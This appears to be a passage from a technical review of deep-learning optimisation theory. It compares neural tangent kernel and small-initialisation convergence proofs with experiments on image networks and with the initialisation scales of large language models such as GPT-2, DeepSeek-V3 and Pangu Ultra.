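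The labels must be Φx plus Gaussian noise, where Φ is a matrix such that (Φ − I)Σ^(1/2) is symmetric with only positive eigenvalues. When Σ is the identity, the target 2x meets this condition but x/2 does not. The residual connections already supply x, and Hera-PSD can only add to it.

Goel and colleagues describe their initialisation as small and Gaussian, but its scale does not go to zero. In the last layer, one factor starts as a random orthogonal matrix times √(μ/2), where μ is a lower bound on the smallest eigenvalue of (Φ − I)Σ^(1/2), so the initialisation uses prior knowledge of the target. The factors also start exactly balanced.

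A further condition keeps the attention scores small throughout training, at most about 1/64 for the sample itself. The largest attention weight is then only about 3 per cent above the smallest, and a larger value matrix makes up for the weak scores. The proof therefore uses the softmax only where it is almost linear.

The numerical requirements are very large. One of the sample conditions is n ≥ 100q³, with q = 2d² log(2n) + log(16/δ), where δ is again the permitted probability of failure. For ten dimensions and δ = 0.1, this condition requires about 2.5 × 10¹³ examples. Even with one dimension, one layer and a residual target of 1, halving the part of the bound that training reduces takes about seven million steps at the guaranteed rate.

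Goel and colleagues also tested the method far outside the theorem's conditions, forecasting a chaotic system with 500 training examples and no penalty. Hera-PSD had a mean test error of 0.27, against 2.2 for AdamW. A simpler version without the positivity constraint that the proof needs had a lower error, 0.04, but they prove nothing about that version.

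## Do trained networks stay close to their starting weights?

The kernel proofs describe networks whose weights hardly move during training, but much narrower networks than the proofs require might also train this way. Soon after the first proofs appeared, researchers began running experiments to see whether real networks do, mostly on image classifiers and later on language models. Their results are hard to compare because they measured different kinds of movement, only some of which must be small for the proofs to apply.

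### What has to stay small?

In the two-weight network, training from (10, 0) moves the weights a distance of 0.1, or 1 per cent of their starting size, and the kernel u² + v² rises from 100 to about 100.02. Yet v grows from zero to 0.1, an infinite relative change. Training from (0.5, 0.5) doubles both weights and quadruples the kernel, from 0.5 to 2, but it still converges exponentially because the kernel never falls below its starting value.

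Convergence therefore requires less than lazy training does: the kernel may change, provided its smallest eigenvalue stays away from zero.

| Measurement | Must it be small for a kernel proof? |
| --- | --- |
| Distance moved by all the weights together | Only smaller than the radius in which the eigenvalue bound holds |
| Movement of each neuron | Yes in the ReLU proofs, so that few neurons switch on or off |
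| Total distance divided by the size of the starting weights | Not in itself |
| Change of the kernel | Its smallest eigenvalue must not fall far; other changes are harmless |
| Change of the hidden features | Not in itself, though features hardly change in the wide lazy limit |

Many experiments report the cosine similarity between the kernel matrix before and after training. Rescaling the kernel doesn't change this number, and changes in small eigenvalues barely affect it. If a kernel has eigenvalues 1 and 0.01 and the second drops to zero, the cosine similarity is still 0.99995, but gradient descent can no longer correct errors along its eigenvector. Small eigenvalues also have little effect on the trace, which is the sum of all the eigenvalues. *Beyond Scaling Curves* (2025) tracks the trace and effective rank of the kernel in small networks, and cautions that these two numbers may not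 capture the whole learning process.

### Making networks lazy on purpose

Chizat and colleagues tested how a network is affected by forcing its training to be lazy, meaning that its weights barely move. They trained a "student" network on labels generated by a smaller "teacher", a two-layer ReLU network with three neurons. The student's initial weights had standard deviation τ. With two-dimensional inputs, 20 neurons and 15 examples, the student reached almost zero training loss from both τ = 0.1 and τ = 2. Its neurons converged to the teacher's three directions when τ was 0.1 but barely moved when τ was 2. Simon and colleagues reproduced this contrast with 200 neurons by changing a multiplier on the output from 0.1 to 30.

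The two kinds of training differed on new data. In 100 dimensions, with 50 neurons and 1,000 examples, the student's test error rose with τ until it levelled off at the error of the linearised network. Widening the student had a similar effect when its output was scaled by 1/√m, but with 1/m scaling the test error stayed close to zero.

Chizat and colleagues then trained VGG-11, an image network, on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. They used Xavier initialisation, subtracted the starting output so that the network began at zero, and multiplied the result by α. Ordinary training has α = 1. As they raised α to ten million, accuracy fell and then reached a plateau. They also trained widened versions of VGG-11 and ResNet-18, with these results:

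| Network | Ordinary training: accuracy on training / test images | Linearised: accuracy on training / test images |
| --- | --- | --- |
| VGG-11, 8 times wider | 99.9% / 89.7% | 61.0% / 61.7% |
| ResNet-18, 7 times wider | 99.4% / 91.0% | 55.0% / 56.7% |

In the linearised runs, every ReLU neuron that Chizat and colleagues checked was active on the same inputs after training as before, so these networks were lazy. Their training accuracy was low, even though a linearised network with this many weights should be able to fit all the images. Chizat and colleagues attribute this to poor conditioning, meaning that some eigenvalues of the kernel are far smaller than others. The exponential convergence predicted by the theory may then be too slow to see. They also cite a linearised network designed to avoid poor conditioning, which reached 77.4 per cent accuracy on the test images.

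The gap in accuracy is indirect evidence that ordinary training is not lazy. *Lazy vs hasty* (George, Lajoie and Baratin, 2022) tested this directly in a ResNet18 trained on CIFAR-10. It tracked the share of ReLU neurons that kept their initial on-or-off state, the cosine similarity between the kernel and its initial value, and the same similarity for the features in the last hidden layer. All three stayed close to 1 throughout training with α = 100, but fell steadily with α = 1, where a large share of the neurons switched state.

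They also found that the two regimes learn examples in different orders. When 15 per cent of the training labels were wrong, ordinary training fitted the correct labels first and the wrong ones late. The linearised network began memorising wrong labels earlier, and its best test loss was higher.

### How the kernel changes during training

In *Deep learning versus kernel learning*, Fort, Dziugaite and colleagues (2020) tracked how the kernel changed as they trained a ResNet20 for up to 200 epochs (passes through the training data) on CIFAR-10 and on CIFAR-100, a version with a hundred classes. They measured the change over intervals of 0.4 epochs, using 1 minus cosine similarity as the distance between two kernels. The kernel changed quickly for the first two or three epochs and then at a slow, roughly constant speed. This also happened with a constant learning rate, so the usual reductions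 in learning rate late in training can't explain the slowdown.

To test whether these changes were useful, Fort and colleagues trained the network normally up to some epoch, replaced it with its linear approximation at that point, and continued training. Linearising after three or four epochs gave an error at least three times lower than linearising at the start. Linearising after 30 to 90 epochs could match the result of 200 epochs of ordinary training. A network may therefore be close to linear late in training even if it was far from linear earlier.

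The kernel limit assumes both very wide layers and very small steps. At the widths tested, lowering the learning rate did not remove the difference in the first few epochs.

Vyas, Bansal and Nakkiran (2022), in *Limitations of the NTK for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning*, disagreed about the slowdown. They took the kernel from a convolutional network at various times in training, refitted it to all 64,000 training images and plotted its test error against training time on logarithmic axes. After a short initial phase, the error fell along a nearly straight line, with no bend to mark a slowdown. Much of the disagreement comes from how they plotted time. A straight line on such axes means that each doubling of training time cuts the error by the same fraction, so the gain per epoch still shrinks. Vyas and colleagues say their results are compatible with the earlier measurements.

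The kernel was nearly constant during the short initial phase, which lasted about 140 batches, or half an epoch, and the network performed much like a linear model using the initial kernel. A plot with one point per epoch would miss this phase. It is the best evidence in these experiments for lazy behaviour in ordinary training from a random start, but it gives little support to a convergence proof because, as Chizat and colleagues point out, the true and linearised paths are always close at first. The proof requires the eigenvalue bound to hold until the loss is nearly zero, and here the two paths separated long before that.

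### Do kernels predict what wide networks learn?

If a network is close enough to its kernel limit, its test error should also fall at the same rate as the kernel's as the amount of data grows. Vyas and colleagues tested this on telling dogs from horses in synthetic images resembling CIFAR-10. The test error fell roughly as n^(−β), where n is the number of examples. They found β = 0.307 for the network, 0.213 for the infinitely wide kernel and 0.185 for the network's own initial kernel. At these rates, halving the error takes about 10 times as much data for the network, 26 times as much for the infinite kernel and 42 times as much for the initial kernel.

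The network used the initialisation scaling that leads to a constant kernel at infinite width, so an unusually small start did not cause the difference. The difference also persisted across large changes in width. Networks with 16 and 1,024 channels in their first layer had exponents of 0.276 and 0.279, compared with 0.307 at 64 channels. With a fixed number of examples, widening the network first improved its accuracy and then made it worse, moving it towards the infinite kernel. The infinite-width theory therefore predicts the direction of change correctly, but the most accurate networks were well short of the infinite-width limit.

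The change in the kernel accounted for most of the network's advantage. Vyas and colleagues trained a network on n examples, extracted its final kernel and refitted that kernel to n examples. The refitted kernel's error was close to the network's. When they instead used a kernel learned from a fixed number of examples, its error fell more slowly than the network's as n grew. Kernels extracted after training on 16,000 and 64,000 images had scaling exponents of only about 0.10.

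Liu, Tai and colleagues (2025), in *Issues with Neural Tangent Kernel Approach to Neural Networks*, made a similar comparison with much wider and simpler networks. They used small steps to train fully connected networks with one or two hidden layers of 10,000 neurons. They generated the data, 1,000 points in 15 dimensions, from a neural tangent kernel and kept a third for testing. Averaged over 50 trials, the networks' root-mean-square error was 0.207 with one hidden layer and 0.192 with two. Most of the corresponding tangent kernels had an error of about 0.063. A kernel that describes untrained networks did almost as well as the tangent kernels, and a standard kernel unrelated to neural networks had an error of 0.104.

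Generating the data from a kernel favours kernel regression, but a network equivalent to that kernel should share the advantage. The equivalence holds when training has converged, and error patterns with small eigenvalues take a very long time to disappear. Comparing test errors can't distinguish unfinished training from a changing kernel, so the result does not prove that the weights moved too far.

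### Do practical networks meet the conditions?

The experiments so far compare behaviour. Wenger, Dangel and Kristiadi (2023), in *On the Disconnect Between Theory and Practice of Neural Networks*, instead checked the conditions of a convergence theorem. The theorem concerns natural gradient descent, a relative of gradient descent that adjusts each step to the local geometry of the network. Like the kernel proofs, it requires the smallest eigenvalue λ of the initial kernel to be positive. It also requires the matrix of derivatives to change by at most √λ/6 anywhere within a distance

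ρ = 3‖y − f(X)‖/√λ

of the starting weights, where y − f(X) is the list of initial errors.

They tested both conditions on a two-layer ReLU network with 16 training points in two dimensions. The smallest eigenvalue rose sharply at a width of about 500, but the stability condition still failed at a width of ten million. In this setting the change in the derivatives shrinks only as m^(−1/6), so halving it requires 64 times as many neurons. A ten-layer WideResNet on 400 CIFAR-10 images had a positive smallest eigenvalue even at small widths, but missed the stability condition by many orders of magnitude, and using more images widened the gap.

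The theorem's conditions fail in practice, but this alone doesn't show that its mechanism fails too. A change of √λ/6 in the derivatives leaves the smallest eigenvalue at no less than 69 per cent of its starting value, but much larger changes need not reduce it at all. Wenger and colleagues also sampled random points at distance ρ, whereas training follows one path and may end closer to the start. Lyu's runs showed that the eigenvalue need not collapse even at widths far below those that a theorem covers.

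Wenger and colleagues trained networks on a sequence of tasks and measured how far the weights moved relative to their starting size. For a two-layer network on rotated handwritten digits, this ratio approached zero as the network widened, as kernel theory predicts. For WideResNets trained to high accuracy on image tasks, it remained large even at widths beyond those used in practice. Wide two-layer networks also forgot less of their earlier tasks, but wide ResNets forgot less only when they had not fully learned each task.

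An average over all the weights can hide large changes in a few of them. In *Experiments with Rich Regime Training for Deep Learning*, Li and Banerjee (2021) ranked individual weights by how far they had moved in networks trained on 10,000 handwritten digits. Most had moved little. But restoring the starting values of the 0.1 per cent that had moved furthest lowered test accuracy at every width, up to 100,000 neurons in the two-layer case. At that width, the network maintained its performance when they reset all but about a tenth of the weights.

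This is limited evidence about the proofs because Li and Banerjee used Adam, whose early steps can change a weight by about the learning rate however small its gradient is. Their learning rate was 0.1, more than 20 times the typical starting weight in the widest network. The proofs concern gradient descent with small steps, which would have moved the weights much less.

### Fine-tuning language models

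Fine-tuning adapts a model already trained on a large amount of text to a new task. In *A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, Malladi, Wettig and colleagues (2022) tested whether fine-tuning is lazy. They fine-tuned RoBERTa-base, a language model trained to fill in missing words, on 14 classification tasks with 16 or 64 examples per class. They turned each task into a fill-in-the-blank problem. To classify a film review, for example, the model chose between "great" and "terrible" as the missing word in a sentence added to the review.

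A kernel computed from the pretrained weights consistently achieved at least 90 per cent of the fine-tuned model's performance on 12 of the 14 tasks. With 64 examples per class, it scored 89.2 per cent on one set of film reviews, against 89.7 per cent for fine-tuning. On a task of classifying questions by type, it scored 77.8 per cent, against 93.2 per cent for fine-tuning. Malladi and colleagues suggest that the prompt for that task, which was just a colon, gave the model too little information. On tasks where the gap between the kernel and fine-tuning was 3 percentage points with prompts, it reached 16 points without them.

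Malladi and colleagues ran two further tests of whether fine-tuning itself followed the kernel, since the kernel could perform well even if it did not. The linear approximation had to recover at least half of the improvement from fine-tuning, and the entries of the kernel had to change by less than twice their size on average. Eight tasks consistently passed both tests as well as the earlier test of the kernel's performance. These thresholds are generous, because a kernel that shrank to zero would pass the second test. Malladi and colleagues say they chose the thresholds by hand and urge readers to look at the underlying numbers.

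Their explanation fits the criterion for lazy training, which depends partly on how much error remains. If a good prompt makes the new task resemble pretraining, the model starts with a small error and needs little adjustment. Their theorem assumes that this initial error signal vanishes as the pretrained model becomes infinitely wide. Under this assumption, fine-tuning is lazy even though the starting weights are not random.

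Later measurements cover larger models. In *Mining Useful General Data for Low-Resource Domain Adaptation*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B to recognise sentiment in financial text and tracked each model's kernel during training. They used LoRA, which freezes the original weights and adds to each weight matrix the product of two small trainable matrices. Each kernel's cosine similarity to the initial kernel stayed above 0.99, although its size changed.

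This is strong evidence that the kernel keeps its main directions, but weaker evidence about the small eigenvalues on which convergence to zero loss depends. Wang and colleagues prove that a model whose kernel is this stable trains almost as if the kernel were fixed, once time is rescaled. At a similarity of 0.99, their bound allows a deviation of about 14 per cent of the kernel's norm, multiplied by the size of the error signal. A deviation of that size could outweigh the correction of any error pattern whose eigenvalue is much smaller than 14 per cent of the norm.

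Other work now builds on the near-linear approximation. *Where You Backpropagate Matters* (2026) states its results in a kernel regime for the model's output head and checks laziness on LLaMA-3-8B. *LARK* (2026), a method for selecting reasoning examples to train on, assumes lazy training and a stable kernel. Simon and colleagues also describe language-model fine-tuning as nearly linear, but they consider linearised networks unrealistic in general because they can't learn new features.

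The two judgements are compatible. Fort and colleagues found that an image network becomes easier to approximate linearly after some training, and a pretrained language model has already trained for a very long time. Near-linear fine-tuning therefore does not show whether pretraining was lazy, nor does it support the width conditions in the kernel proofs, which assume random starting weights. A proof for fine-tuning would need a lower bound on the kernel's smallest eigenvalue throughout a ball around the pretrained weights.

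Nor is all fine-tuning near-linear. Rahimi Afzal, Esmaeilbeig and colleagues (2026), in *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models*, note that the distance from the pretrained weights can be substantial, and they make training lazier by penalising it. They add (λ/2)‖θ − θ₀‖² to the loss, where θ₀ is the pretrained model and λ is now the strength of the penalty. For squared error and constant λ, they prove that the distance after time t is at most

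2K‖f(X) − y‖(1 − e^(−λt))/λ,

where f(X) − y is the list of initial errors and K bounds how fast the outputs change with the weights near θ₀. Without the penalty, the corresponding bound grows in proportion to t. With it, the bound never exceeds 2K‖f(X) − y‖/λ, so a large enough λ keeps the weights inside any chosen ball.

With constant λ, however, the penalty prevents training from settling at zero loss unless the pretrained model already fits the data. At weights that fit the data perfectly, the gradient of the squared error is zero, but the penalty still pulls towards θ₀. Rahimi Afzal and colleagues partly avoid this by switching the penalty off for weights where it would work against the reduction in loss, but they prove their bounds on the gap between the true and linearised models only for constant λ.

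## Are real networks started with weights as small as the proofs require?

Reports on large language models often give the standard deviation of the initial weights, which can be compared with the thresholds in the theorems. A convenient unit is 1/√d, where d is the model's width (the length of the vector that represents each token). For a square weight matrix, the simple Xavier rule sets the standard deviation to this value.

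OpenAI initialised GPT-2 (2019) with weights at a scale of 0.02, regardless of the width d. Hang, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Complexity Control Facilitates Reasoning Ability of LLMs*, describe 0.02 as a common default. This value is smaller than 1/√d up to a width of 2,500 and larger beyond it. Sirovatka, Jaghouar and colleagues (2026), in *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report*, used 0.5/√d for their three Trinity models and note that DeepSeek-V3's value of 0.006 fits the same formula. *Pangu Ultra* (2025), a report by Huawei's Pangu Team on a model with 135 billion parameters, uses a rule called TinyInit, which sets the scale to √(1/(2dL)), where L is the number of layers, in this case 94.

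The last column of the table gives the γ for which the standard deviation equals d^(−γ). The standard scale has γ = 0.5, and a larger γ means smaller initial weights.

| Model | Width d | Starting standard deviation | 1/√d | Ratio | γ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-2, smallest | 768 | 0.02 | 0.036 | 0.55 | 0.59 |
| GPT-2, largest | 1,600 | 0.02 | 0.025 | 0.80 | 0.53 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 7,168 | 0.006 | 0.012 | 0.51 | 0.58 |
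| Pangu Ultra | 12,288 | 0.00066 | 0.009 | 0.07 | 0.78 |
| Trinity Nano | 1,024 | 0.016 | 0.031 | 0.5 | 0.60 |
| Trinity Mini | 2,048 | 0.011 | 0.022 | 0.5 | 0.59 |
| Trinity Large | 3,072 | 0.009 | 0.018 | 0.5 | 0.59 |

Pangu Ultra starts with weights about 14 times smaller than 1/√d, and all the others start within about a factor of two of 1/√d. Engineers and theorists use "small" differently. The Pangu report describes √(2/(5d)), or 0.63/√d, as the "small initialization" that language models widely adopt, but this scale would be standard in most of the theorems.

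The thresholds in the theorems are usually much lower. These are the earlier examples again, before unspecified constants:

| Setting | Example | Orders of magnitude below a standard start |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Linear self-attention | width and prompt length 1,024 | 2 |
| Matrix sensing | n = 1,000, condition number 1 | 3 |
| Matrix sensing | n = 1,000, condition number 2 | 23 |
| Two-layer ReLU classifier | 10 examples, μ = 0.1 | at least 32 |
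| Two-layer ReLU classifier | 100 examples, μ = 0.1 | at least 632 |

Pangu Ultra starts with weights about one order of magnitude smaller than standard. None of these theorems covers a real language model, so starting with larger weights than they require does not prove that such a model violates a condition it needs. But the ReLU threshold shrinks exponentially with the number of examples, and language models train on trillions of tokens, so no practical initialisation could meet a condition of that form.

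Only the linear self-attention condition comes close to practice. It limits the product of the query and key matrices. In Pangu Ultra, each of these matrices starts 14 times smaller than standard, so their product starts about 190 times smaller. The theorem requires a factor of about 180 at width 1,024, but about 1,200 at Pangu Ultra's width if the prompt is equally long. The theorem also requires a special pattern of starting weights, which Pangu Ultra does not use.

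### Normalisation turns scale into a learning rate

Modern transformers contain normalisation layers, which rescale each token's vector to a fixed size. The common version, RMSNorm, divides a vector by √(the mean of its squared entries + ε), where ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero, and then multiplies the result by a trained gain.

If the output of a weight matrix W goes straight into such a layer, doubling W doesn't change the function the network computes, because the normalisation removes the factor of two. The gradient with respect to W halves, because the same change in W now rotates it only half as far. A gradient descent step of size η therefore changes W by a fraction proportional to η/‖W‖², so smaller initial weights have the same effect as a larger learning rate. With initial weights 14 times smaller than standard, the effective learning rate is about 190 times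 higher.

Sirovatka and colleagues normalise the queries, the keys and the output of every attention and feed-forward block in the Trinity models. This cancels the scale of most of the weights, including the query, key, value and output matrices, apart from the effect of ε. The scale of the gates and of the final output layer still matters. Pangu Ultra also normalises the output of each block. Chen and Luo's calculation, in which each small matrix multiplies the output by the starting scale, does not apply to networks normalised in this way.

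The trained gains then determine how much each block contributes at the start. In Pangu Ultra they begin at 0.283/√94 for attention and 0.432/√94 for the feed-forward blocks, so each block adds a vector with entries of about 0.03 or 0.04. If these vectors are roughly independent, all 94 layers together add entries of about 0.52. This is about as large as the embeddings, the token vectors that enter the first layer, which start at 0.5. Making the weight matrices smaller would not change that.

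### Adam and Muon leave zero differently

The theorems about escaping from zero mostly assume gradient descent or gradient flow, where weights move slowly when the gradient is tiny. Language models are usually trained with a version of Adam, which divides each weight's gradient by a running average of that gradient's size, so its early steps are about as large as the learning rate η.

The table shows how much this matters in the earlier small networks by comparing how long they take to reach a product of ½. The idealised version of Adam used here moves every weight at the fixed speed η in whichever direction lowers the loss.

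| Start | Gradient flow | Fixed speed, in units of 1/η |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Two weights, both 0.01 | 4.6 | 0.70 |
| Two weights, both 10⁻⁶ | 13.8 | 0.71 |
| Two weights, 0.01 and −0.00999 | 12.2 | 0.72 |
| Three weights, all 0.01 | 99 | 0.78 |
| Three weights, all 10⁻⁶ | about a million | 0.79 |

With fixed-speed updates, the starting scale hardly affects the escape time, and starting near the bad line u = −v barely delays escape. Real Adam adds a small constant to the denominator (10⁻⁸ for Pangu Ultra), so extremely small gradients still produce smaller steps.

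Fixed-speed updates also remove the mechanism behind many alignment proofs, in which the strongest direction grows exponentially faster than the others. Condensation can still occur because, early in training, the gradient of the value matrix in Chen and Luo's model has rank one, and so does the matrix of its signs. Fixed-speed updates would therefore still align the columns of the value matrix, but with the signs of the label-weighted sum of the tokens instead of the sum itself. This may help explain why Chen and Luo saw condensation with AdamW even though their proof is for gradient flow.

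Sirovatka and colleagues train the hidden layers with Muon, which orthogonalises each matrix update so that the gradient's strong and weak singular directions get steps of about the same size.

The starting scale may also stop mattering early in training. Pangu Ultra's learning rate climbs to 0.0001 over 4,000 steps. If it rises linearly and a weight's updates all have the same sign, the weight moves by its starting size in about 230 steps, or about one billion of the 13.2 trillion training tokens. For a starting size of 1/√d, the same calculation gives about 850 steps. Both would take longer if the updates varied in sign.

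### Weights that start at exactly zero

Some weights in practical models start at zero, but usually only in one of the matrices being multiplied. In LoRA, one of the two small matrices usually starts random and the other at zero, so the model initially behaves as it did before fine-tuning. Some residual networks set the last matrix of each block to zero, which makes every block an identity map at first. Chen and Luo cite a 2021 paper by Bachlechner and colleagues that combines zero initialisation with residual blocks in transformers.

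In the two-weight network, these correspond to (1, 0), an unbalanced start from which the loss falls exponentially, whereas the extreme case of a small start is the saddle at (0, 0).

Scaling down the residual output matrices is a milder version of the same idea. The Pangu report describes dividing these matrices' starting weights by √L as common practice, so a single standard deviation may not apply to every matrix in a published model.

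### Small starts in controlled tasks

Several experiments vary the scale of the initial weights, mainly to find out what a network learns rather than whether training converges. *Initialization is Critical to Whether Transformers Fit Composite Functions* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) uses the tokens 1, 2, 3 and 4 to stand for adding 5, adding 1, subtracting 2 and subtracting 8. Each sequence contains a number x followed by two of these tokens, along with irrelevant numbers, and the correct answer applies both operations to x. Of the 16 ordered pairs of tokens, the training data gave correct answers for 14, gave the wrong answer x − 6 for (3, 4), and left out (4, 3). For the missing pair, a network that had learned the separate operations would answer x − 10, while one that treated the two orders as equivalent would answer x − 6.

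They trained transformers with one attention head, a width of 400 and various depths. Small starting weights favoured the answer x − 10, while larger ones favoured x − 6. Deep networks with very large starting weights did poorly even on pairs from the training data. Their closer comparison of two-layer networks used γ = 0.8 for x − 10 and γ = 0.5 for x − 6, giving starting weights of about 0.008 and 0.05. The query weights condensed only with the smaller starting weights.

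For each random seed, Zhang and colleagues tried nine learning rates and kept the highest accuracy for each answer, then averaged over three seeds. The map of outcomes therefore shows what a network can learn from each start with a favourable learning rate, not what it typically learns. In a separate test at γ = 0.5, higher learning rates and stronger weight decay, which pulls weights towards zero, also made the network more likely to learn the separate operations, so a small start is not the only way to get this result.

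The trend also held for the GPT-2 architecture on the same task. On three other datasets, networks with smaller initial weights and stronger weight decay generalised better, but these comparisons can't separate the effects of the two changes. For PrOntoQA, a set of synthetic reasoning problems, γ rose from 0.5 to 0.7 while weight decay rose from 0.01 to 0.1.

*An Analysis for Reasoning Bias of Language Models with Small Initialization* (Yao, Zhang and Xu, 2025) trained a two-layer transformer of width 200 on a mix of two tasks, with γ = 0.3, 0.5 and 0.8. In the reasoning task, the answer was the sum of three numbers in the sequence. In the memory task, each combination of numbers had its own random answer. At γ = 0.3, the training losses on the two tasks fell at nearly the same rate, and the loss on unseen sums hardly changed. At γ = 0.8, the network learned the sums, including ones it had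 not seen, much faster than the random answers.

Their explanation is that when weights are tiny, a token's embedding initially moves according to the distribution of answers in the sequences that contain it. In the addition task, a larger number shifts that distribution upwards, so different numbers soon get different embeddings. In the memory task, the distribution is the same for every number, so the embeddings stay similar.

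Yao and colleagues also tested a memory task in which the random answers came from a range that depended on the numbers in the sequence. The network learned this task much faster than the original memory task, although both required memorisation. This supports their explanation, but it also suggests that the bias is towards tokens with distinctive answers rather than towards reasoning itself.

They trained GPT-2 on a mixture of PrOntoQA and TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories, and the loss fell faster on PrOntoQA. They report this run only at γ = 0.8, with no standard initialisation for comparison, so it does not show that the small initialisation caused the difference. PrOntoQA's reasoning problems may be easier to predict.

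### Small starts in larger language models

Hang and colleagues' 2025 experiments used much more data, but they too changed weight decay along with γ. In models with 0.9 billion parameters trained on 600 billion tokens, moving from γ = 0.5 and weight decay 0.1 to γ = 1 and weight decay 1 raised the score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from 21.8 to 40.2 per cent. With 2.4 billion parameters and a trillion tokens, the same change raised the score from 52.8 to 63.8 per cent.

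For the larger model, Hang and colleagues chose γ = 0.58 because smaller initial weights tended to cause sudden spikes in the loss. At a width of 2,048, this gives a scale of 0.54/√d, almost the same as in DeepSeek-V3 and the Trinity models. The initial weights were therefore more than half as large as the comparison model's, while weight decay was ten times stronger. In smaller models with a weight decay of 1, the weights ended at similar sizes from every initial scale they tried. The larger model's result is thus weak evidence for small initialisation.

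*Small Initialization Matters for Large Language Models* (2026) is the best test so far. Hang, Yao and colleagues compared γ = 0.5 with γ = 1 in models with 0.1 to 1.5 billion parameters, trained on 36 billion tokens. The smaller initialisation lowered the validation loss by about 0.05 in the smallest model but only 0.003 in the largest.

They traced the shrinking benefit to two parts of the architecture, RMSNorm and attention. RMSNorm includes a constant ε, usually 10⁻⁵. At width 2,048 and γ = 1, the embeddings have a mean square of only 2.4 × 10⁻⁷, so RMSNorm scales their entries to about 0.15 instead of 1. Reducing ε to 10⁻¹² lowered the largest model's loss by 0.038 at γ = 1 and by 0.001 at γ = 0.5. The small initialisation also strengthened the attention sink, a tendency to put too much attention on the first token. Adding a trained gate to each attention head lowered the loss by a further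 0.047 at γ = 1 and 0.004 at γ = 0.5.

With both changes, γ = 1 raised the largest model's average score on eight benchmarks from 22.5 to 25.0 per cent. Some scores were close to chance. On MMLU, where guessing among the four answer options would score about 25 per cent, the score rose from 25.3 to 27.1 per cent. The loss is therefore better evidence than the benchmarks. Mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the network for each token, showed the same pattern.

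The loss became worse again when γ rose above 1. Hang and colleagues explain this by comparing the size of a block's output with that of the embeddings. After normalisation, a token's vector has entries of size 1. Two random matrices with standard deviation d^(−γ) reduce this to d^(1−2γ), whereas the embeddings have entries of size d^(−γ). The ratio of block output to embeddings is therefore d^(1−γ), so the two are equally large at γ = 1. Above γ = 1, the blocks add too little and the network starts close to the identity map. The best initial standard deviation in these experiments was about 45 times smaller than 1/√d at width 2,048, which is still far from the limit of zero that many theorems study.

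Training also went roughly as the theory describes. At γ = 1, the stable rank of the first layer's query matrix fell sharply and then rose, while at γ = 0.5 it declined slowly from a high value. But Hang and colleagues list only one peak learning rate for each model size. For the largest model it is 0.0002, which is about 40 per cent of a typical starting weight at γ = 1 and 1 per cent at γ = 0.5. Part of the benefit of the smaller start may therefore come from larger steps relative to the weights. Tuning the learning rate for each value of γ would help to separate the two effects.

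### Does Pangu Ultra apply the principle?

Chen and Luo write that small initialisation helps transformers learn the reasoning in data instead of just memorising it, "a principle already applied in realistic LLM training". They cite the Pangu Ultra report for this.

The report describes a small initialisation called TinyInit. The comparison model used √(2/(5d)) for most weights and √(2/(5dL)) for the residual layers. With L = 94 layers, TinyInit makes most weights about 9 times smaller but those in the residual layers about 12 per cent larger. The embeddings start at 0.5, which is not small.

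However, the Pangu Team introduced TinyInit and the extra normalisation to keep gradients stable in a very deep network, not for reasons related to memorisation. They report that TinyInit made the loss fall faster and improved performance on later tasks, and they suggest that it works by keeping weight sizes more consistent across the model.

*Pangu Ultra* reports tests of TinyInit after training on 102 billion tokens. Accuracy rose by 4.8 percentage points on C-Eval, a test of Chinese knowledge, by 3.3 on LAMBADA, which asks for the next word of a passage, and by 2.9 on MMLU. The gain was no larger on an altered version of BIG-bench, a broad collection of tasks that is the most relevant of the four to reasoning, where accuracy rose by 2.7 points. The comparison has no separate scores for mathematics, code or memorisation. The paper instead attributes the final model's strong reasoning to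 0.8 trillion tokens of training data chosen for that purpose.

Pangu Ultra is good evidence that starting a large model's weights at about a tenth of the usual scale can help, but it did not test the principle that Chen and Luo describe. Its initialisation has not become standard either. The Trinity models use a simplified version of Pangu Ultra's normalisation but keep their starting weights at 0.5/√d.

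## Can the conditions be weakened or removed?

Standard starting weights are larger than many small-initialisation theorems allow, and ordinary training moves them further than the kernel proofs allow. Two results from 2026 drop both restrictions. One covers multi-layer transformers but guarantees only a small gradient. The other guarantees convergence to the lowest loss, but only for two-layer linear networks. Both still require smaller steps than those often used in training.

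### Convergence from almost every start

Wang proves that gradient descent on squared error, for a broad class of residual networks, reaches weights with a small gradient from almost every starting point (all but a set of zero volume). The networks' building blocks must be analytic, meaning that a convergent power series describes them near each point. Softmax, tanh and GELU are analytic, but ReLU is not because it has a kink at zero.

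Take N examples with d outputs each, and let μ be the smallest eigenvalue of the neural tangent kernel at the current weights, counting all Nd outputs. Then

‖∇L‖² ≥ (2μ/N)L.

This is a PL inequality whose constant μ changes with the weights, as it did in the two-weight network. The kernel proofs show that μ stays close to its starting value, whereas Wang shows only that μ is never exactly zero.

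The eigenvalue μ is zero only where a certain sum of squared determinants is zero. This sum is an analytic function of the weights and inputs, and an analytic function that is non-zero somewhere vanishes only on a set of zero volume. One example with a non-zero determinant therefore proves that μ is non-zero for all weights and inputs outside a set of zero volume. Wang constructs such an example by feeding a GELU layer N different multiples of a single vector and expanding GELU as a power series.

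The weights must also stay out of the bad set at every later step of training. This can fail for some step sizes. On the loss ½x², for example, a step size of 1 sends every starting point to x = 0 in one step. Wang proves that at most finitely many step sizes in the allowed range can cause this kind of collapse. For all others, the set of starting points that ever reach the bad set has zero volume.

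The last part of the proof keeps the weights in a bounded region, where smoothness holds. It uses a reference point θ*, which can be any stationary point, and a local dissipative condition. Within distance R of θ*, wherever the gradient is larger than a tolerance ε, the condition requires

∇L(θ)·(θ − θ*) ≥ −ρ‖∇L(θ)‖².

This limits how far a step can move the weights away from θ*. Each step of size η adds at most η(2ρ + η)‖∇L‖² to the squared distance. The step size must be at most (2 − δ)/β for some δ between 0 and 2, where β is the smoothness constant of the region. Each step then lowers the loss, and the squared gradients add up to at most 2L(θ₀)/(δη). The weights therefore stay within

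R² = ‖θ₀ − θ*‖² + (4ρ + 2)L(θ₀)/δ

for non-negative ρ and η ≤ 1.

### What the theorem costs

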